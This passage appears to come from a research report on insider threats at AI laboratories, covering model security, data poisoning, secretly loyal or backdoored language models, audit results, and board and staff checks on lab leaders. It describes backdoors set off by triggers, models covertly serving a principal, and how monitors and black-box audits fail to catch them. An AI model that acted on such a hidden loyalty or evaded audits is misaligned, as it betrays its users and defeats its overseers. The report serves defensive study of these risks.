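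Anthropic had narrowed the promise shortly before. A policy revision that month removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who had persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who could request more access to them. That could cover many of the engineers best placed to steal a model. Two-person approval still applies to these people, but Anthropic could meet its standard without being able to stop them.

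The limited promise suited Anthropic's main concern, which was that criminals or terrorists might steal the model. It would be much less suitable for a model that could help its own developers seize power. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, so the 2025 exclusion is better evidence of what the company was willing to guarantee then than of its defenses now.

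Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly SL2 security for models with dangerous hacking abilities, and SL3 or higher for models that could greatly speed up AI research. SL2 includes no specific defenses against insiders, so a laboratory could follow the SL2 recommendation and still be unprepared for a disloyal employee.

### Misuse without removal

Even if custody kept the weights perfectly secure, an insider could still ask the model for a computer virus and leave with the answer without moving the weights.

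Nuclear forces use different controls to guard against removal and unauthorized use, but counting warheads helps detect both. If a crew fires a missile, its warhead will be missing at the next count. A model's weight file stays the same however many forbidden requests the model answers, so an investigator would need a record of the requests.

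## Whether covert use and tampering can be detected

A log of requests helps an investigator only if improper requests look different from proper ones, and at a laboratory they often do not. An insider can use an internal model for private ends, such as planning a cyberattack, or alter a model to serve someone's interests. Both acts leave the weights on the company's servers and consist of steps that staff take every day, since most of a laboratory's work is querying and changing models.

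### Private use of an internal model

An engineer who asks a helpful-only model how to break into a hospital's network may be measuring how dangerous the model is, which is ordinary safety work. A chief executive who asks which senators might change their votes may be preparing for a hearing. The same questions could also be the first step in a crime or a seizure of power, and no log records the intent that distinguishes these cases.

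Banks can detect hidden trades more easily than laboratories can detect covert model use, because every trade involves another party. A trader can hide a real trade from his own bank, as Kerviel did, but the other party still expects payment. When that payment eventually falls due, the bank's records won't match the other party's. A covert session with a model involves no other party and leaves the laboratory with no debt to settle, so it might never be discovered.

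Automated monitors can read far more requests than people can, but when misuse is rare, most of their alerts are likely to be false. If a laboratory's staff sent its models a million requests a day, ten of them illicit, a monitor that flagged 90 percent of the illicit requests and only 0.1 percent of the rest would raise nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A reviewer would then have to separate the nine illicit requests from those of hundreds of colleagues with good explanations.

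Heavy use is easier to find. Running a model occupies chips, so a laboratory can compare the hours its chips ran with the hours its approved jobs account for, much as a nuclear plant compares its plutonium with its records. If a company with 100,000 chips keeps records accurate to 1 percent, someone who secretly takes over 5,000 of them will leave a gap well above the margin of error. An hour's conversation with one copy of a model is too small to detect this way, and Kastner's fictional chief executive started with conversations of that kind.

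### From sabotage to secret loyalty

The crudest tampering makes a model worse or stops its training. In one alleged case, TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former intern surnamed Tian of tampering with a training project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed him in August for "maliciously interfering" with the work, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

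ByteDance said Tian had disrupted one research project and, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, dismissed rumors that losses ran to millions of dollars and thousands of chips. Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reports that Tian was first author of a prize-winning paper published by the department he allegedly sabotaged. His colleagues would therefore have had little reason to find his code changes odd.

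Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because a damaged model does worse on routine tests. They worry more about subversion, in which the model keeps working but also advances the attacker's interests. The mildest form is a political bias, which standard tests would probably reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would look for opportunities itself instead of waiting for a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 were not yet capable enough to do this, although later ones soon might be.

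*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) arranges these possibilities along two dimensions. One is how widely the loyalty activates, from only in response to a single password to a constant search for chances to help the principal, the person or organization the model secretly serves. The other is how freely the model then acts, from one fixed response to whatever it judges most useful. The examples in the table are illustrative.

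| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates on a narrow trigger** | A password makes the model insert one particular flaw into code | A password makes the model help the principal in whatever way suits the task |
| **Activates whenever the model sees a chance** | The model adds the same endorsement to any conversation where it might help | The model looks for openings in all its work and decides what to do with each |

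Existing methods for finding backdoors work best on models in the top left of the table. Many search for an unusually short path from some input to some output. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a model in the bottom right has no such path, because nobody specified its behavior in advance. The model would still have to represent who its principal is and treat that person's interests as special, and researchers with access to its internals might learn to recognize this.

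### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

No one has publicly shown that a frontier model has a secret loyalty. The nearest public case is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking the model for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and immigration.

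Willison looked for an instruction behind this and found none. Grok readily printed its system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, and it did not mention Musk. Another user who asked the same question saw the model look up Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it consulted Musk's views when asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added a line to the prompt telling the model not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

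This is weak evidence that anyone at xAI planted a loyalty in Grok, but it shows that a model can favor its developer's owner without anyone telling it to. It also shows how much detection can depend on luck. Users caught the behavior because Grok displayed its searches. If Grok had learned Musk's opinions in training and repeated them without searching, users would have seen only a one-word answer.

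Two months earlier, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, including a video of a cat. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* recounts the company's explanation that someone had changed the system prompt in violation of its policies. The unauthorized change reached the public, and people noticed it because the replies were absurd. A more careful insider would have made a change with less obvious effects.

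### How few documents a backdoor needs

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to plant a behavior. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data so that a trigger phrase would make the model produce gibberish.

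The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

Spot checks would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the largest models trained on about 260 million documents. An auditor who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9 percent chance of finding even one of the poisoned ones.

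The experiment used a behavior that is simple to teach and obvious once it appears, and frontier models have many more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, so a laboratory could not count on later training to remove a backdoor.

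Outsiders can already tamper with models to some extent. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on, which let users get around its safety rules. An insider could add such text directly to the training set.

### Auditing a model with a planted loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a loyalty planted in a model. The researchers retrained three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favor one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants.

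The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to activate it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations that named the right politician but lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1 in 100 where the views favored somebody else.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, in which the auditor can study a model's answers but cannot look inside it. They questioned the models directly, wrote the start of an answer for the models to continue, and let the models write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and converses with the model. They repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge.

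| Level | What the auditor knows | Result for the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | No detections |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | No detections |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates the loyalty | No detections |
| 4 | Level 2, plus who the principal is | 0 to 17 percent of attempts, depending on model and method |
| 5 | Both the activating condition and the principal | 40 to 50 percent of Petri's conversations |

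Even the result at level 5 is less reassuring than it looks. The smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of Petri's conversations before any tampering, because extreme prompts can draw extreme answers from a normal model. Auditors therefore need a comparison, which Lamerton and Roger made at level 5 by running the methods other than Petri on the 7-billion-parameter model with the real principal's name and with the names of four other politicians. The loyal behavior appeared in 18 percent of attempts for the real principal and 4 to 8 percent for the others.

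The samples were small, with 20 Petri conversations per model at each level and 30 attempts for each of the other methods. Thirty failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of up to about one in ten. The models were also far weaker than frontier systems, and their loyalty was narrow. A loyalty that operated all the time would give auditors more chances to see it. Forethought may have had that kind in mind in January 2026, when it guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time.

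Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven worst-rated conversations came from the poisoned part. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated did. Finding one poisoned conversation could start an investigation, but a share roughly 20,000 times smaller than 3 percent was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

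A loyalty may need more training data than a backdoor, which would help defenders. In the same study, a simple backdoor took hold within 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. Attackers might get around this by using data that looks innocent. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, who trained models on ordinary answers written by a model instructed to love the United Kingdom. They removed every open reference to the country before training, but the new models still came to favor it. Even a filter designed with exact knowledge of the attack did not stop it. Favoring a country is much simpler than scheming on its behalf, and nobody knows whether the method could produce scheming.

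### Signed checkpoints, data records and access to the weights

Tampering with the weights can be detected because it changes their digital fingerprint, which copying leaves unchanged. The nuclear practice of sealing a container therefore works better against tampering than against copying.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that laboratories stop anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, and audit the finished model. Forethought, which calls the note rough, suspects that frontier companies now do only the audit. If so, an insider could replace the model afterward.

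Signed checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, would prevent the swap. Once a model has passed its audits, the laboratory computes the checkpoint's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. Each server recalculates the fingerprint before it loads a model and rejects any file without a valid signature. The signature also has to cover the system prompt, because the change that made Grok talk about South Africa did not touch the weights.

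A signature proves that a file is the one the signer approved, but not that the file was free of tampering when it was approved, so a loyalty planted before the signing would go undetected. It also does not protect against a chief executive who can order the keyholder to sign, unless several people who do not answer to him hold the key, as with the internet's root key.

Data provenance records cover the earlier stages by showing where each piece of training data came from, who added it and which training run used it. Combined with signed checkpoints from different points in training, they allow a check similar to nuclear material accounting. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training with the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. A large amount of unrecorded data would produce a mismatch, but a few hundred documents might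 escape detection, because two runs on the same data can differ slightly and repeating all of a frontier model's training would cost too much.

Even if the record failed to prevent an attack, an investigator who found a loyalty could use the record to trace the data back to the person who added it. The record would also help guard against loyalties that are passed from one model to the next. Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups describes a chief executive who has loyal AI systems plant the same loyalty in each new generation without any other human knowing. Each time, they would have to change the next model's training, and the record would cover that change.

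Auditors with white-box access can also examine the model's weights, which might reveal a loyalty that does not show in a black-box test. *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed software project, claims that a white-box test perfectly separates loyal from normal versions of a small Qwen model similar to the one on which the black-box audits failed. Others would need to repeat this result on larger models before anyone could rely on it.

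More established work is less encouraging. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results of a US intelligence research program that spent several years looking for backdoors. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones. Working backward from a model to find the backdoor's trigger was more successful but took far more computing power. The program's researchers considered large language models an unsolved problem, and they could not be sure of removing a backdoor completely even after finding it.

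Researchers also found that models often develop similar weaknesses from ordinary training data, without any attacker. A suspicious preference in a model therefore does not prove that someone tampered with it, as the Grok 4 case illustrates.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 language models with various planted behaviors. White-box tools sometimes helped, but an automated investigator did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that performed well in isolation did not help the investigator. Access to the weights gives an auditor more information, but in 2026 it did not reliably produce better audits.

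### Whether secret loyalties are easier to stop than misalignment

Banerjee has argued elsewhere that secret loyalties should still be easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. He gives five reasons, but because he worries most about company leaders and hostile states, each has to hold when the attacker runs the company.

Banerjee first suggests that a procedure for planting a loyalty in a model might also reveal how to detect one. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could plant loyalties in test models and learn what traces they leave. He calls this a weak claim and says only that it is possible. It looks weaker still against a chief executive, who controls the company's computing power and can find out how its audits work. Forethought warns that an attacker who can practice against the defenders'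 tests may have a very strong advantage. An outside auditor would need secret tests and a great deal of its own computing power.

He also thinks defenders could focus on what people tell AI systems. An attacker would probably have an AI do the technical work, and would have to explain the task in fairly plain language. Someone reading the chat logs could spot the request even if the AI's work was too complicated to follow. This helps against an engineer, but a chief executive may be able to switch the logging off or choose who reads the logs. An AI monitor could also be compromised. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that screens conversations for dangerous content. The argument holds only if someone outside the leader's control keeps the logs and runs the monitor.

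Banerjee's third reason is stronger. Misalignment might affect every laboratory's models at once, because all of them face the same technical problem, but a secret loyalty exists only where somebody planted it. A chief executive does not control his rivals' models, so their systems can check his. Davidson hoped that having several laboratories would provide this same protection. It fails if one company pulls far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

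Catching an attacker once may also be enough to end the threat. A laboratory can dismiss an engineer who plants a hidden loyalty in a model and then retrain the model, whereas misalignment might reappear in the next training run. But if the attacker is the chief executive, staff cannot dismiss him, and they would also need to prove his involvement. A model that favors him is evidence that he benefits, but it does not prove that he ordered the change. Grok 4, for example, looked up Musk's opinions, although there is no evidence that he asked for this. Data records linking the change to the chief executive's order would make the case much stronger.

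The last reason is that few people are plausible principals. Banerjee counts perhaps 25 who deserve high priority, plus 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. Auditors can test for loyalty to each of them, whereas they cannot test for every way a model might be misaligned. This reason is stronger when the suspect is the chief executive, who would be near the top of any list.

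Knowing whom a model is loyal to would save an auditor a lot of work. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible principal with each condition that might activate the loyalty, using perhaps 20 audits per pair. Testing 25 principals with 1,000 conditions would take 500,000 audits, while testing only the chief executive would take 20,000. The auditor would still have to guess the right condition, since auditors who knew only the principal found the loyalty in at most 17 percent of attempts on the main models. A model that obeys whoever enters a password would be even harder to audit, because there is no particular name to test.

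## Whether boards, staff and company structure can restrain a laboratory's leadership

If an auditor found that a model was loyal to its laboratory's chief executive, someone would still need the power to act on the finding. Company law has dealt for decades with a financial version of this problem, which accountants call management override of controls. Senior managers can make or order a false entry in the books even when the ordinary checks work well. Auditing standards treat override as a risk at every company, including those whose managers seem honest.

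Auditors look for signs that managers have overridden controls in every audit. They examine unusual entries in the books, check whether managers' estimates tend to make results look better, and ask whether large, odd transactions have a business purpose. An auditor at a laboratory could do much the same by listing every time an executive gained new access or had a log switched off, and asking why.

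### How company law checks executives

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires companies listed on a US stock exchange to have an audit committee of directors independent of management. The committee hires, pays and oversees the external auditor, so a chief executive cannot simply dismiss an auditor who raises problems. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify the accounts, and either can face up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying false ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can seek to bar someone from running any listed company.

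Bank regulators can ban an executive from the whole industry. In 2020, more than three years after leaving Wells Fargo, former chief executive John Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million fine over the millions of accounts that the bank's staff had opened without customers asking for them.

Enron had an audit committee and a leading external auditor, but both deferred to management. In 1999, the board exempted the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, from its conflict-of-interest rules so that he could run partnerships that did business with Enron. In 2000, the auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, which gave it a reason to keep the managers happy. When a vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about the accounts in August 2001, the chairman asked a law firm that had worked on some of the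 deals to investigate. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

Volkswagen's fraud continued for years after the United States and Europe tightened their audit rules. The company's auditors checked its accounts, not its engine software, which detected official emissions tests and cut pollution until they were over. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring the cars' exhaust while driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models.

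A laboratory could have accurate accounts and a tampered model. Company law also mainly protects investors, who might lose nothing if a chief executive misused a model and might even profit from it. Financial audit rules are therefore a useful precedent for making an inspector independent of the company's leaders, but somebody would have to extend the inspection from money to models.

### The founders' emails

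OpenAI's founders worried about concentration of power long before they had a powerful model. They set up the laboratory as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2017 they discussed adding a for-profit company to pay for computing. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main donor, wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the board.

Ilya Sutskever gave his warning about a dictatorship in a September 2017 email to Musk and Sam Altman, which he also wrote on behalf of another co-founder, Greg Brockman. In the passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Sutskever uses Musk's own fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to argue against giving Musk control. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive.

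Musk left the board in February 2018. The following year, OpenAI created a for-profit company that its nonprofit controlled. Investors could earn a limited return, but the nonprofit's board had a duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive, by then Altman. This arrangement partly addressed the concern in the email, since no founder held a controlling stake.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

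The board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. It had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so if he and Brockman opposed it, the other four all had to agree. They did, and told him on a video call. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples.

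The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It had no board seat and no vote on the decision.

Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. Murati took his side. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, and within hours Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory.

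By Monday, most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

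Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. Altman gave up his seat and accepted an outside investigation of the events. He regained the seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

Many people took Altman's reinstatement as evidence that the board's check on him had failed. The board always had the legal power to dismiss him, but OpenAI could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work with any staff it hired. If the board had held out, it might have been left in control of a nearly empty company. On this reading, a board cannot in practice remove a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep, even if the bylaws allow it.

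Others think the board had a workable power but used it badly. It had no successor who could hold the company together, and it gave staff and investors no evidence that might have persuaded them. The law firm that investigated found that the directors had acted within their authority, but too quickly and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced.

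Toner has defended the secrecy, saying the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. They may have been right, but secrecy also prevented them from winning over the people they would need afterward. An audit committee has an easier task, because it can routinely investigate an executive without signaling that it plans to dismiss him.

The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a leader tampered with a model. The directors complained of a pattern of dishonesty, which is hard to prove in a weekend, and the law firm found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Staff might have reacted differently to a log of the chief executive ordering engineers to corrupt a training run. But the directors would have needed access to such a log, and Toner says Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's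 safety processes.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. Ruwitch (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

On 18 May 2026, a jury in California took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late. The judge agreed, and Musk said he would appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jury answered only the questions about time limits, not the allegations themselves. The verdict therefore leaves open whether a court would remove a laboratory's leader for abandoning its mission. It does show that a private lawsuit can be a weak check when the plaintiff must discover the wrongdoing before a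 deadline passes. Musk also owned a rival laboratory, which gave him a commercial reason to sue.

### Who can remove the leaders now

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and can appoint and replace its directors. Altman's job depends on those directors. But at first almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's board could add little independent judgment. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but that power does not obviously extend to stopping an executive from using an unreleased model in private.

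Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has gone further in separating the choice of directors from ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in November, adds a single special share for its seven co-founders that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose those three. The Trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs an extra approval.

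The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; the board would have to do it. If the three directors whom the founders choose opposed the move, all four of the Trust's directors would have to support it, much as all four of Altman's opponents had to agree in 2023. If each of the four had a 90 percent chance of being convinced by the evidence, independently of the others, the chance of convincing all of them would be about 66 percent. The Trust could replace a director who refused, but that would take time.

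*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October and that Amodei had the casting vote if the board split evenly. The vacancy made the problem worse because the board could have split three to three, leaving the decision to him.

It is also unclear how secure the Trust itself is. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that investors could use this provision to override the trustees. The company's charter has since become more protective, as loops found no way in it to convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one without the Trust's agreement. But the agreement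 that governs the Trust was still private in October, so outsiders could not check whether it contained another way to do so.

The founders' share is a form of multi-party authorization, because Amodei needs a majority of the seven founders to direct its votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The majority requirement protects the company against one founder acting alone, but the seven are not independent in the way that root-key officers are. They have worked together for years, and two of them, Amodei and Daniela, are siblings. Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors,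 according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Suppliers could also influence a laboratory in a crisis. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic but have no vote on general matters. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, yet it helped reverse the board's decision. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, although the contracts do not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company.

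Meta's board could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, but he could then vote the directors out. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 60 percent, although he owns only about 13 percent of the company. Outside authorities can still impose costs on Meta. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years.

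Musk has even firmer control of xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reports that SpaceX's share offering left him with about 85 percent of the votes. Only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive, and he owns most of that class. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected that these rights have no time limit. It wants companies to end unequal voting within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep it.

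| Laboratory | Who can remove the chief executive | Who inside the company could check his use of internal models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The board and the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the Trust elects | The board, including its safety and risk committee |
| Meta | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Directors who depend on his votes |
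| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk alone | Directors who depend on his votes |

The last column describes powers that directors could use, but outsiders cannot tell how often they use them. Directors of a US company can generally inspect records that bear on their duties, which could include the logs of a chief executive's sessions with a model. But they would need a reason to ask, and the people who prepared the records would normally work for the chief executive. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state. These summaries need not cover a chief executive's private sessions.

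The share offerings brought Anthropic and SpaceX under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Both count as "controlled companies", which exempts them from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors, but they still need independent audit committees, and their chief executives must certify the accounts. Regulators can also act against a dominant leader. In 2018, the SEC accused Musk of misleading investors with a post about taking Tesla private. In a settlement, he gave up the chair of Tesla's board for at least three years but remained chief executive.

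### Staff as a check

The letter from OpenAI's employees was probably the strongest show of staff power at any laboratory, and it protected the chief executive. Employees can also use that power against management. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google signed a protest against a Pentagon contract for AI that analyzed drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. These employees knew what the project was for, unlike the staff in Kastner's story.

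Resignations restrain a leader more when many people leave together. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and built a rival laboratory, but OpenAI carried on without them. The people who object most are likely to go first, which leaves the leader with a more compliant staff.

It takes only one person to report a plan. If 20 people know of it and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent. If fear of losing money halves each person's chance, the chance of a report falls to 64 percent. If only three people know, it is 27 percent even when each has a 10 percent chance of reporting. This check therefore weakens as AI lets a leader operate with fewer staff.

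For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused in 2024 even though he believed it would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms that May, Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

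Evidence from other industries suggests that employees who expose wrongdoing are worth protecting. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed about 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. But in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or moved to different work. California now protects some laboratory staff who report catastrophic risks, and a later section covers proposals for wider protection.

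A private company can decide who may sell its shares and when, which gives it power over current and former employees. After a public offering, once staff can sell on the open market, they depend less on the company's goodwill. But those who still hold shares, or are waiting to receive them, have a new reason to avoid a scandal that would lower the price. Anthropic's founders each owned about 240 million shares before the offering, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that wealth.

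Anthropic has also created a class of shares for employees other than the founders. Holders have no claim on profits and can vote on only a few matters. The board still chooses the chief executive.

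## Whether private firms in a race will keep costly controls

For a board that wants strict insider controls, much of the burden is lost time. The company bears all of the delay, while much of the harm the controls prevent would fall on other people.

Suppose a control costs a laboratory $100 million a year, mainly by delaying its models, and removes a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a theft that would cost the laboratory $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. On average, the control saves the laboratory only $20 million a year, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will not adopt it. With everyone's losses included, the control saves $520 million a year, more than five times its cost.

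Perhaps $90 million of that $100 million cost is business lost to a faster rival. If a rule made both companies adopt the control, neither would lose that business to the other, and the control would cost each only about $10 million. It would then be worth the money to both, even if neither cared about harm to outsiders.

A company has its own reasons to stop thieves, since its weights and methods are among its most valuable property. It has much less financial reason to stop its chief executive from using a model in private. If incentives alone decided spending, a laboratory would probably spend the most on keeping outsiders out and the least on controlling its leaders.

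### What strong security costs researchers

Under strong security, researchers would often have to wait for approval to run some experiments, install new software, or get back into a workspace that a false alarm had locked. A researcher who runs one-day experiments back to back completes about 20 in a working month. If each one needs an approval that takes half a day, and she cannot prepare another while she waits, the number falls to about 13.

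Some experiments would not happen. A large set of results can reveal information about the weights, so a security team might refuse to let it leave the protected network. This would especially hinder interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and produces a lot of such data. Researchers might also be unable to use the newest models as assistants until someone had checked that they were safe to trust. That restriction will slow research more as models do more of the work.

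Compartments slow work by reducing the number of colleagues with whom researchers can discuss an idea. Researchers may also repeat an experiment because they never saw another team's results. People who joined for the open atmosphere may enjoy the job less.

Even replacing risky software creates new risks. Researchers rely on many packages that outsiders maintain, and any of them could contain malicious code. A laboratory could write its own versions, but fewer users would have tested them for flaws, and the laboratory would have to hire more engineers, any of whom could plant a flaw deliberately.

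Strict controls may hinder safety research more than other work, because much of it involves giving many people access to the most capable models and testing those models in many ways. A manager can therefore argue that a strict control would make the company's models less safe, whether out of sincere concern or just to move faster.

Other controls take little money or time. In an October 2026 report carried by Mint, the *Wall Street Journal* described how OpenAI trains its staff to resist spies. The company tells them to wipe whiteboards, use privacy screens on public transport and avoid wearing its logo outside the office. It also warns them about strangers who strike up conversations at playgrounds and agents who offer sex or romance. Anthropic and Google give their employees similar warnings. These measures don't delay training runs, so a laboratory's willingness to adopt them is weak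 evidence that it would accept controls that do.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by NDTV, that the company was slow to accept more expensive controls. They said employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

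One of their main complaints was that OpenAI did not apply the need-to-know principle. It stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could study sensitive projects unrelated to their job. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search through it. Staff also kept much of their research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace chat service.

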